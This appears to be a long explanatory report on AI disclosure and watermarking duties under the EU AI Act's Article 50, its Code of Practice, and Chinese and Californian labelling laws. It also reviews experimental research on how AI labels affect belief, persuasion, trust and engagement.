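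A provider outside the EU has to comply if people use its system's output in the EU. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't remove the duties. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty, even if they post a deepfake on social media, but someone who regularly earns money this way does. If a company commissions an advertisement but doesn't control how the agency uses AI, the agency is the deployer, not the company, even though viewers may never have heard of the agency.

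### Telling people they are dealing with AI

This duty applies when an AI system communicates directly with a person in a two-way exchange. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI can send the first message. Spam filters, recommendation feeds and transcription tools don't count, because nobody converses with them.

The provider can leave out the notice if the AI's nature is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. An average member of the likely audience should have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't, because even customers who know that chatbots exist may think a person is writing the replies.

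One clear notice at the start is usually enough. Calling the system an "assistant" doesn't count, and neither does a line in the terms and conditions or a statement that "this system uses LLMs". The Commission also expects reminders in riskier settings, such as insurance and complaints handling. So an insurer's telephone agent called Robin should introduce itself as an AI, and it will probably need to repeat this in a long call about a refused claim. It must also say that it is an AI if the caller asks or seems confused. This protects callers more than the model developers' own rules about sincere questions.

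Undercover police systems can be exempt if a law authorises them. The exemption doesn't cover a chatbot or hotline that the public uses to report crimes, so a witness must be told that an AI is taking the statement.

### Agents and the people they act for

The Commission wants an agent to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The plasterer should therefore learn that software wrote the email and that it was acting for Sam. Sam's personal use is exempt from the deployer's duties, but the exemption doesn't affect disclosure because the duty to design the agent properly falls on its provider.

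A provider often can't predict whether an agent will meet a person or another program. The Commission says the provider should then design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including someone acting for a company. A label at the top of an email is one accepted method. The guidelines also mention the EU's digital identity wallets as a way to verify an agent's identity and authority, which would help a plasterer who doubted that Sam had sent the agent.

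The text of Article 50 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The duty to name Sam is the Commission's interpretation, based on the need for accountability. The interpretation is sensible because the plasterer needs to know who will pay, but a provider could challenge it in court.

This duty doesn't cover calls between machines if the results aren't meant to reach a person. The marking duty also excludes web requests and browser actions. Article 50 therefore probably wouldn't have required Perplexity to identify its shopping assistant to Amazon's servers, at least while the assistant was only browsing and buying. If the assistant had written to a human seller about a late parcel, it would have had to identify itself.

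### Marking, and what needs no mark

A provider must mark what its system generates and make a detector for the mark publicly available. The provider can use a mark that the model company has already added, but remains responsible if that mark isn't good enough. Without that option, the claims vendor might have to build a watermarking system for a model it doesn't control.

The person who receives the content must get the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes this to mean the moment when someone opens the detector to check an item. This is probably the only workable reading, since people can't see these marks. Under this reading, a provider can comply fully even if most recipients never learn that AI was involved.

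Several kinds of output need no mark:

- Source code, including the comments inside it and configuration files.
- Output that passes only between machines, with no person seeing it.
- Intermediate steps, such as an agent's written reasoning or material used only inside a film or product workflow. The final output still needs a mark.
- Very short text, such as single words, image captions and button labels.
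- Technical business material that only a limited set of staff will see and that the company won't share outside.

If the claims product uses one model to summarise the claim file and another to write the letter, the summary needs no mark when it passes straight to the second model. Suppose the summary leaves out that rain came through the hole in the roof, and the second model treats the ceiling damage as old. A detector might show that AI wrote the letter, but nothing in the letter would point to the faulty summary. The insurer would need the vendor's logs to find it.

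Software companies don't have to mark AI translations, but the Commission is less clear about whether publishers have to label them visibly. When discussing published text, it gives the example of an AI translation of an article that needs no label because a person has reviewed it. This suggests that an unreviewed translation might need one.

### The Code of Practice

The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. The European Commission plans to review it at least every two years.

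The Code generally requires pictures, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF to be marked with both signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of the metadata, although the Code doesn't name it. Fingerprints and logs are optional.

Text that isn't in a file can't carry metadata, so one layer of marking is enough. Freshfields reports that the Code requires a watermark for such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The threshold makes technical sense because watermarks are hard to detect in short passages, but it can exempt text with serious consequences, such as a 100-word letter refusing a claim.

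Signatories must also offer a free detector, though smaller providers may charge heavy users if running it is expensive. Someone checking a picture with no visible mark currently has to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared tool or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

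The Code also requires a signatory's AI system, when asked to edit a marked picture, to keep the existing metadata where this is technically feasible. In the example of the newspaper's roof picture, this rule would apply to a photo editor with AI features if its maker had signed the Code, but not to an ordinary publishing system that shrinks the picture afterwards.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed, including 103 for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section, with 56 signing both. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and Adobe aren't on it, although Adobe already attaches Content Credentials, so the list is a poor guide to which companies mark their output. Midjourney and Adobe must comply with Article 50 in the EU whether or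 not they sign.

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate. The Commission says that authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It says other companies should expect more requests for information and should compare their own methods with the Code's. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that signing is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory actually does.

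### Deepfakes and text for the public

The legal meaning of "deepfake" is wider than the everyday one. It covers realistic AI-made images, audio or video of people, objects, places or events that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The Commission includes things that don't exist but plausibly could. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't a deepfake, but an advertisement that makes a real product look better than it is can be one.

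The newspaper's picture of a storm-damaged roof would probably qualify if it looked like a photograph. Readers of a news story would reasonably take it as evidence of the storm, even though the house may not exist. As the deployer, the newspaper must label the picture. An editor's approval doesn't remove this duty, because the exception for reviewed material covers only text.

A deepfake needs more than a hidden mark. Under the Code, as Freshfields explains, the label should normally be embedded in the content itself and recognisable without a click. A visible label in the corner of the roof picture would survive a screenshot that destroyed the picture's manifest, though someone could still crop the label out. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can use a less intrusive notice, unless they are also informative.

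The duty is much narrower for text, covering only text that someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission's examples include a summary of a town council's decision, a storm warning from a weather service and a listed company's report to investors. Novels and a consultant's private advice to a client are outside the duty.

Even this text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's standard, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off.

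Deloitte's report for the Australian government would have tested this rule if it had been published in the EU, because it concerned public administration and the department published it. To rely on the exception, Deloitte would have needed to show that someone had checked the facts, which would have been hard because the report cited books that don't exist. But the missing label would have been noticed only after a reader found the false references.

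Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether a publisher qualifies for the exception. The Code requires signatories to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to document how they organise reviews, but not to record each review. Newsrooms therefore don't have to fill in a form for every article, but a regulator checking whether a particular article was reviewed has little evidence beyond the publisher's general procedures and any errors in the text.

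### What the claimant would learn

Suppose the insurer, the vendor and the claimant with the damaged roof are all in the EU. The employee presses "draft letter", checks the draft against the policy, changes a sentence and sends it.

The vendor must mark the draft, and no other disclosure duty applies. The letter is new text, so it goes beyond standard editing, and it leaves the company, so the exemption for internal business material doesn't cover it. If the vendor's product was on the market before August, the marking duty began on 2 December. The insurer needn't label the letter, because the Commission doesn't treat private correspondence as published text. The claimant isn't interacting directly with an AI, because a person reviewed and sent the letter.

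The mark may not help the claimant. If the draft appears in a text box, the Code requires at most a watermark, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. The employee's changes and any exact quotations from the policy make the watermark harder to detect. Even if it is still detectable, the claimant has to find a detector that recognises it. The vendor must provide one, but the insurer doesn't have to reveal who the vendor is. Every company in the chain can therefore comply with Article 50 without the claimant learning that AI was involved.

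Small changes in how the insurer works would produce different duties:

| What the claimant receives | Visible or spoken notice | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| A phone call with an AI agent | Yes, at the start | Yes, with a possible exception for live, unrecorded audio |
| An AI's automatic email reply to a question | Yes | Yes, with the Code's exception for very short text |
| A letter that AI drafted and an employee checked | No | Yes, with the same exception |
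| A letter that an employee wrote and AI translated | No | No |
| An AI-written public guide to storm claims, with no human review | Yes, if it concerns a matter of public interest | Yes |
| The same guide after a proper review | No | Yes |

The third row applies only if the employee really checked the letter. The Commission says the "mere possibility" of human review must not be used to avoid disclosing an AI, and that a person must have properly reviewed and sent the message. If the employee approves 200 replies an hour without opening them, claimants who wrote in with questions are arguably dealing with the AI.

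But the duty to tell them falls on the vendor, which designs the product, even though what matters is what the insurer's employee did that afternoon. The vendor's customers may not read every draft, so the vendor could add a notice to every reply and let staff remove it only after they have opened and edited the draft. This wouldn't prove that anyone had read the reply carefully, but it would stop the most obvious abuse.

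The claimant might learn more under EU data protection law, which lets people ask a company who has received their personal data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must normally name the actual recipients. The claimant could therefore find out that the claim file went to the vendor, and probably to the model company too. That would strongly suggest that AI was involved, but it wouldn't show which letters the AI drafted.

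The claimant would have stronger rights if software alone had made the decision about the ceiling. Companies must tell people about fully automated decisions with significant effects and give them meaningful information about the logic. An insurer would answer that its employee decided, and the claimant would again have to show that nobody had really considered the claim. The AI Act also requires companies to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for damaged roofs.

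UNION Vienna Insurance Group Biztosító, a Hungarian insurer, has signed the deployers' section of the Code. That section covers only deepfakes and published text, so the insurer has made a commitment about any deepfakes in its advertising but not about its claims letters.

### Fines and complaints

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for failing to label a deepfake, while a small software vendor with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000 for failing to mark every letter it drafts.

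National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office is responsible only where one company supplies both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore be responsible for ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle the claims product.

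Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. This helps someone who recognises an undisclosed chatbot, but is much less useful to someone who can't see that a letter lacks an invisible mark. Regulators can test products themselves, and can easily check for marks by generating a few hundred drafts and running the detector on them. They have had little time to do so. According to the European Commission (2026), enforcement powers began on 2 August, and older systems, including most of the products discussed here, didn't have to mark anything until December.

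It is also unclear who is liable when a mark disappears. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) considers a hypothetical case in which a provider marks a deepfake with a robust method, but someone removes the mark and spreads the deepfake online. The firm finds no clear answer in the Code on whether the provider would be liable because its mark failed or the platform because it carried the content.

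### Platforms in the EU, China and California

Under the AI Act, a social network that only carries other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so it doesn't break Article 50 by stripping a manifest. The Commission still "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help users detect AI content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels for realistic fakes as one measure. This gives regulators some leverage over Instagram or TikTok, but it doesn't require platforms to preserve every mark when content is uploaded.

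China gives platforms much more to do. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a compulsory technical standard. AI services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata, and must add a visible or audible label to content that might confuse the public, including text. Platforms have to check what users upload:

- If the metadata shows that AI made the item, the platform must label it as AI-generated.
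- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, it must say that the item may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must label the item as suspected AI content.

Platforms must also add their own name or code to the metadata, so it can list more platforms as the item spreads. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. In April 2025, before these measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China made missing labels a target of a national campaign against AI misuse.

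California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, originally covered only the companies that make generative systems. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users that generate images, video or audio, but it doesn't cover text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that includes their name, the system's version and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in violation counts separately.

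AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027. Social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services, and search engines with more than two million monthly users will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it reliably shows AI involvement, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly remove this data where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include a record of where a picture came from.

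| What the platform receives | EU's AI Act | China | California from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture with a readable AI record | Encouraged to keep the record and help users see it | Must label the picture | Must keep the record where feasible and show users that it exists |
| A screenshot with no record | No duty | Must label it as suspected AI if it finds traces of generation | No provenance data to show |

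California's rule targets the failures Indicator found in its audits, where platforms received a signed record but showed users nothing. Platforms that read only the plain metadata field will also have to read signed manifests. But a platform can comply without labeling a screenshot of the content.

China's rule can help platforms catch that screenshot, but it also leads to more mistakes. A platform looking for "traces" of AI has to rely on AI detectors, which will sometimes lead it to label a genuine photograph as "suspected". That might be tolerable for a holiday picture, but the label could do real harm on a photograph of a flood that officials would prefer to play down, and a government that controls what platforms publish has little reason to correct it.

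California's version seems the better model for the EU, because it requires platforms to pass on information they already have rather than guess. It would still leave gaps earlier in the chain. For example, neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act stops the content delivery network that serves a newspaper's pictures from removing their manifests before anyone shares them.

These platform rules don't help with a private letter. California's AI Transparency Act wouldn't cover the claims product, because it produces text and because the public can't use it. In China, an AI writing service must put a visible label on text that a user exports, but may supply an unlabelled version if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the service keeps a log for at least six months. China's rules for generative AI also exclude companies that don't offer it to the public, so a product sold only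 to insurers may be exempt.

California has a law that covers private letters, but only in health care. Since January 2025, under AB 3030, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to contact a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. If California extended the same rule to insurers, they would have to tell the claimant that AI wrote a letter only if no employee had read and reviewed it.

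## Do labels change what people believe and whom they trust?

Suppose a law like California's did apply to insurers, and the letter about the roof ended with a disclosure that AI wrote it. The claimant might stop believing that the policy excludes the ceiling, think less of the insurer, or phone to contest the decision. Researchers have usually measured these reactions separately, and a label that affects one often has no visible effect on the others.

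Some of the first experiments dealt with news. A 2022 paper stated its finding in its title, "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less", and a co-author looks back on it in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed AI had produced the whole story. Readers can distrust an author and still find the reasoning convincing, so labels may be a weaker defence against AI propaganda than these results suggested.

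### Arguments about public policy

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested persuasion directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it and rated their support again. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as salaries for college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told a random third of participants that an expert AI model had written their message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

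The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label moved them 0.11 points more than messages with no label, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. If the label reduced the messages' effect, it was probably by no more than about 18%.

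Messages with the AI label scored about 1 point lower than messages with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, but among older participants the difference was about 3 points. The comparison between the AI label and no label matters more for the law, since text that people write will normally have no label.

Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. But Gallegos and colleagues report that 31% of the people who saw no label correctly guessed that AI had written the message, which would shrink any difference the label made.

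Earlier studies sometimes found a larger penalty, partly because they measured how persuasive people judged an argument to be rather than whether it changed their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named AI as the author. But a reader may give an AI's essay a low rating and still be persuaded by it to favour salaries for athletes.

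A larger British experiment from the same summer had more mixed results. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed people an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

| | Gallegos and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
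|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,601 Americans recruited online | 3,861 British adults sampled at random by address |
| Text | A message on one of four policies | A news article on one policy, either one-sided or balanced |
| Author named by the AI label | An expert AI model | ChatGPT |
| Support for the policy, compared with no label | 0.11 points higher out of 100 (not significant) | 0.022 lower on a 5-point scale (not significant) |
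| Perceived accuracy | No significant difference | 0.163 lower on a 5-point scale |
| Engagement | No significant difference in wish to share | Interest in the policy 0.096 lower on a 4-point scale |

The British readers rated the labelled article as less accurate, by about 4% of the scale's range, but supported the policy just as much. The Americans showed no such doubt, possibly because their label described the AI as an expert. Real labels seldom do this, so the British wording is closer to what people will see.

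The British evidence on persuasion is weaker, however. Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, and had no comparison group that hadn't read it. They therefore couldn't tell whether the article had persuaded anyone, and if it hadn't, there was no persuasion for the label to undo.

They had expected the label to lower perceived accuracy more for a one-sided article, because readers might see it as a machine trying to manipulate them. The label had about the same effect on both versions. It had a smaller effect on the half of participants who were first shown a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. The published figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation and by about 0.24 among those who hadn't. Part of the effect may therefore have come from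 surprise, at a time when about half the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

### Pictures that serve as evidence

A label saying that AI made something should matter more for a photograph than for an argument. A photograph of an explosion is evidence of an explosion only if a camera was there, while an argument for paying college athletes is equally good whoever wrote it.

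Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested the effect of labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had a label under the picture. After an unrelated task, people rated how much they believed the post's claim.

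In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the picture lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If half of the people who saw no label scored above a certain level of belief, about 44% of those who saw this label would. A label describing the picture as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which would mean about 37% scoring above that level instead of 50%.

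The plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI did reduce sharing and liking. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share things because they are entertaining or personally relevant, and a fake can still be entertaining when it is labeled.

Platforms can add an "AI-generated" label automatically if a picture arrives with a readable record. A warning that the picture is misleading does more to discourage sharing, but someone has to check the claim first. Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show how either label would affect an honest illustration of storm damage.

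### Trust in the person who discloses

Readers can also distrust the person who used the AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

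Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann call this problem the *transparency dilemma*, because people who try to be open are trusted less.

Their explanation is based on legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. Glessmer (2025), an academic's commentary on the paper, explains that people gain little trust by following the unwritten rules of a job but lose a lot by breaking them. Doing the work oneself is often one of those rules. Students trusted the teacher more if a human teaching assistant had done the grading than if AI had, so delegation alone doesn't explain the loss of trust. People also trusted an AI system that did a task alone more than a human who used AI for the same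 task.

This is compatible with the policy experiment, where the label had little effect, because Gallegos and colleagues asked about the message and Schilke and Reimann asked about the person. *LLM or Human?* (2026) measured both. Readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not a label said its creator had used AI, but when it did, they thought the creator was less qualified and had made less effort. Similarly, a claimant could accept that the ceiling isn't covered and still decide to find another insurer.

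Some of the loss of trust may be deserved. Students who expected a professor's judgment and got a model's have learned something relevant about the professor. Glessmer asks whether we should want people to see such uses of AI as legitimate. The objection to using AI is much less convincing for proofreading, because the author has done the work readers care about.

### When it pays to keep quiet

Saying nothing about AI use avoids the penalty for disclosure but risks a larger one. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further if someone else reveals the use, for instance after running a detector. Ober gives percentages for disclosure but doesn't say how much further trust falls after exposure.

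Even without that number, we can work out roughly when a designer would keep more trust by staying silent. Let *d* be the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the trust lost if undisclosed AI involvement is exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. A designer who stays silent loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is less than *d*/*e*.

A designer who would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing AI use, but 40% if exposed, keeps more trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If exposure would destroy all of the client's trust, silence is still better when the chance is below 20%. Few people who use AI on a short piece of work face a chance that high, since journals and the Linux kernel's maintainers both struggle to prove undeclared use.

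The odds of exposure rise over a long relationship. If each job has a 5% chance of exposure, a designer who hides AI use in ten jobs for the same client has a 40% chance of being caught at least once. A firm like Deloitte, which depends on repeat business and whose reports strangers may check line by line, has more reason to be open than a freelancer who will never meet the client again. Exposure can lose a firm money as well as trust, as when Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

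Competition makes it more tempting to keep quiet about using AI, because a designer who discloses it may lose a job to one who used the same tool and said nothing. In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe this as a choice between a backlash now and a worse one later. They leave open whether the penalty for disclosing will fade as AI spreads.

Leaving out a label doesn't always preserve trust, either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines marketplace reviews in which readers suspect that AI wrote a book with no AI label. This kind of suspicion also falls on honest writers, and it gives everyone a reason to say "no AI used", even those who used it.

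Organisations could change these incentives in several ways:

- They could raise the chance of exposure. Glessmer reports that Schilke and Reimann recommend either leaving disclosure voluntary or making it compulsory and enforcing it, perhaps with AI detectors. Glessmer calls the detectors questionable, and a false accusation would punish someone who had nothing to disclose.
- They could lower the cost of disclosure by agreeing which uses are acceptable. A design studio that tells clients at the start that it uses AI for early sketches has less to confess later. This is also one of Schilke and Reimann's recommendations.
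- They could make the rule apply to everyone. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that trust fell under both voluntary and compulsory disclosure. But if every designer has to disclose and the rule is enforced, a client can't avoid the notice by choosing a rival, so the honest designer is no longer at a disadvantage.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure looks less like an admission of wrongdoing when the law requires it. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (2026), a study of advertisements, found that clear information about AI's role made the process of creating an ad more credible and improved attitudes to the ad. The effect was stronger when there was a sign that the advertiser was complying with regulations. An insurer might therefore lose less trust with a footer reading "the law requires us to tell you this" than with a notice it chose to add, but the footer would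 also give the claimant less reason to admire the insurer's honesty.

### Readers of ten newsrooms

News organisations face the same dilemma. In earlier research by Trusting News, a project that helps journalists earn trust, 94% of people said they wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. In its later study, *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put disclosures on real stories and invited readers to take a survey.

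After reading the disclosure, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. These figures are a poor estimate of the label's effect. Respondents had to judge the label's influence on themselves after the question drew their attention to it, and no comparison group read the stories without a label. The respondents were volunteers, and 92% were white and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. Trusting News acknowledges that people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer.

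Two controlled experiments with a broader sample of Americans gave milder results. In the first, disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents made a fictional news organisation seem slightly less trustworthy. Disclosing that AI had written the first draft did not reduce trust by a statistically significant amount. This is odd, since drafting seems a larger intrusion than transcription, and it may be due to chance in the sampling. In the second experiment, which used stories from USA Today and Swiss Info, a disclosure about AI summaries had no statistically significant effect, and one about translation made virtually no difference.

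The two experiments differed in more than the task. Participants in the second saw the name of a real news brand and a link to its AI policy, either of which could have reassured them. Trusting News therefore can't tell whether readers mind translation less or trust Swiss Info more than an invented publisher.

The first experiment also compared short and long disclosures. Confidence was highest with no label or with a label saying that no AI was used. Among labels that disclosed AI use, confidence rose as they added explanations of how the newsroom had used it, who had checked the result and why the newsroom had used it.

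A smaller study suggests the opposite. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed note among 40 participants. According to *Unspectacular Feed*'s summary, detailed notes led readers to check sources more but reduced reported trust and subscriptions, even though readers preferred the detail.

Both results could be right. A detailed label can reassure readers who have already noticed that AI was involved, but its length also alerts readers who would have overlooked a shorter one. Trusting News found that people noticed its longest label most often. A publisher that cares only about its trust ratings would do best with no label, and next best with one that few people see.

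### Clicks and likes

Most of these studies asked people what they thought or would do, but advertising lets researchers observe what people actually do. A widely quoted figure, a fall of 2.23 percentage points in click-through rates, comes from *Is that your best effort?*, a paper by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice in the *Journal of Business Research* (June 2026). According to MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure*, the paper combines eight studies, using both experiments and data from Meta.

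MediaCat UK doesn't report the click-through rate without a disclosure, which makes the size of the 2.23-percentage-point drop hard to judge. The advertiser lost 22% of its clicks if the rate started at 10%, but 56% if it started at 4%.

Patil and Rice found that disclosure made people think the advertiser had put in little effort, and so expect a poor product. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. This fits the legitimacy explanation, because a potter who advertises handmade bowls with an AI-generated picture seems to have broken a promise that a company selling automated accounting never made.

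Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully of the University of Southern California found a similar pattern on TikTok after the platform introduced a disclosure policy. They analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes.

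Posts with an AI label may differ from unlabeled posts in other ways, so the TikTok data alone can't prove that disclosure caused the fall. Eight experiments found an effect in the same direction and helped explain it. Viewers felt a weaker bond with a creator who disclosed AI use, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. Doubts about the quality of the content did not explain the result. Disclosures that mentioned the creator's effort reduced the loss, although Schilke and Reimann found that reassuring wording didn't remove it.

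An industry study by the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video advertisements and found no decline in any measure of performance, according to TV Tech's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. But many viewers were unaware of the AI despite the labels, a limit that matters for the law. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that only 38% of viewers were aware of the AI when the label was an icon, and 49% when text stayed on the screen. Viewers preferred icons, even though icons made the fewest of them aware of the AI.

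An advertiser could therefore satisfy a labelling rule with an icon, lose few sales and leave most viewers unaware that AI made the advertisement. The EU's common icons could have the same weakness. Regulators should test how many people notice and understand a label before they accept it as disclosure.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how many people notice the label can explain some of the differences in results. In the Trusting News experiments, more than 80% of people noticed a disclosure at the side or bottom of an article, compared with 44% for one that appeared only when they moved the cursor over it. On translated stories, 26% noticed the cursor version. If a label lowers trust by 10 points among people who see it and only 26% do, average trust falls by 2.6 points, which could easily go undetected in a small study. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants also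 said they had overlooked the label, so its effect on those who read it may have been larger than the average.

The wording of a label matters too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The difference makes sense if the labels describe different amounts of human work, but it also gives publishers a reason to label everything "AI-assisted".

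The subject of the picture also matters. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* tested labels on false pictures about climate change and immigration, and found limited effects overall. For immigration, notes written by other users worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. An "AI-generated" label shows these viewers how the picture was made, but doesn't address its claim about migrants.

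How people react to a label also depends on what they believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles written by humans. Telling readers that AI wrote a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A labeled letter from an insurer may therefore draw more suspicion if the insurer labels one letter in ten than if it labels every letter. Most of the experiments described here showed each person a single item, so they provide little evidence about a feed where labels are common.

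Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, confirm that the effects vary widely. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* reports that labels lowered the credibility of content modestly on average, but by very different amounts across studies. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), two of the panel's scientists warn that a badly designed label may do nothing or backfire.

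The panel found more consistent results for short explanations that people read before the misleading content, such as a reminder that AI systems make errors. These lowered the content's credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The panel also found that people have become more sceptical of false AI-made pictures while finding false AI-written text more credible. The EU's rules on visible labels are stricter for pictures than for text, so they focus on the medium where people have already become more careful.

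The other meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers reactions to AI in general, from shopping advice to robots. It combines 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded to AI less favourably by about 0.2 standard deviations, but results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find strong dislike or strong preference. The dislike shrank over time, almost to zero for judgments of performance or competence, and was smaller in more realistic studies.

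This, like the British experiment with the short explanation, may mean that the penalty for disclosure will fade. But familiarity doesn't reliably bring acceptance. Schilke and Reimann found that frequent users of AI still trusted other people less for using it. In the newsroom survey, people who used AI at least weekly were more favourable to disclosures, yet 31% of respondents under 35 said they were "much less likely" to trust a labelled story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over. People may come to think that AI writes good letters and still resent receiving an AI-written letter from someone they expected to write it personally.

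## Do labels help people judge when to rely on AI?

A claimant who trusts AI-drafted letters less will contest more incorrect letters, but also more correct ones. Most studies of belief and trust can't show whether lower trust leads to better decisions, because they measured how people felt about an item without checking whether the feeling was justified.

### When lower trust makes decisions worse

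Take an AI that gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Without a label, people accept 90% of everything.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Label cuts all acceptance to 80% | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Label cuts acceptance of wrong answers to 50% and changes nothing else | 72 | 10 | 82 |

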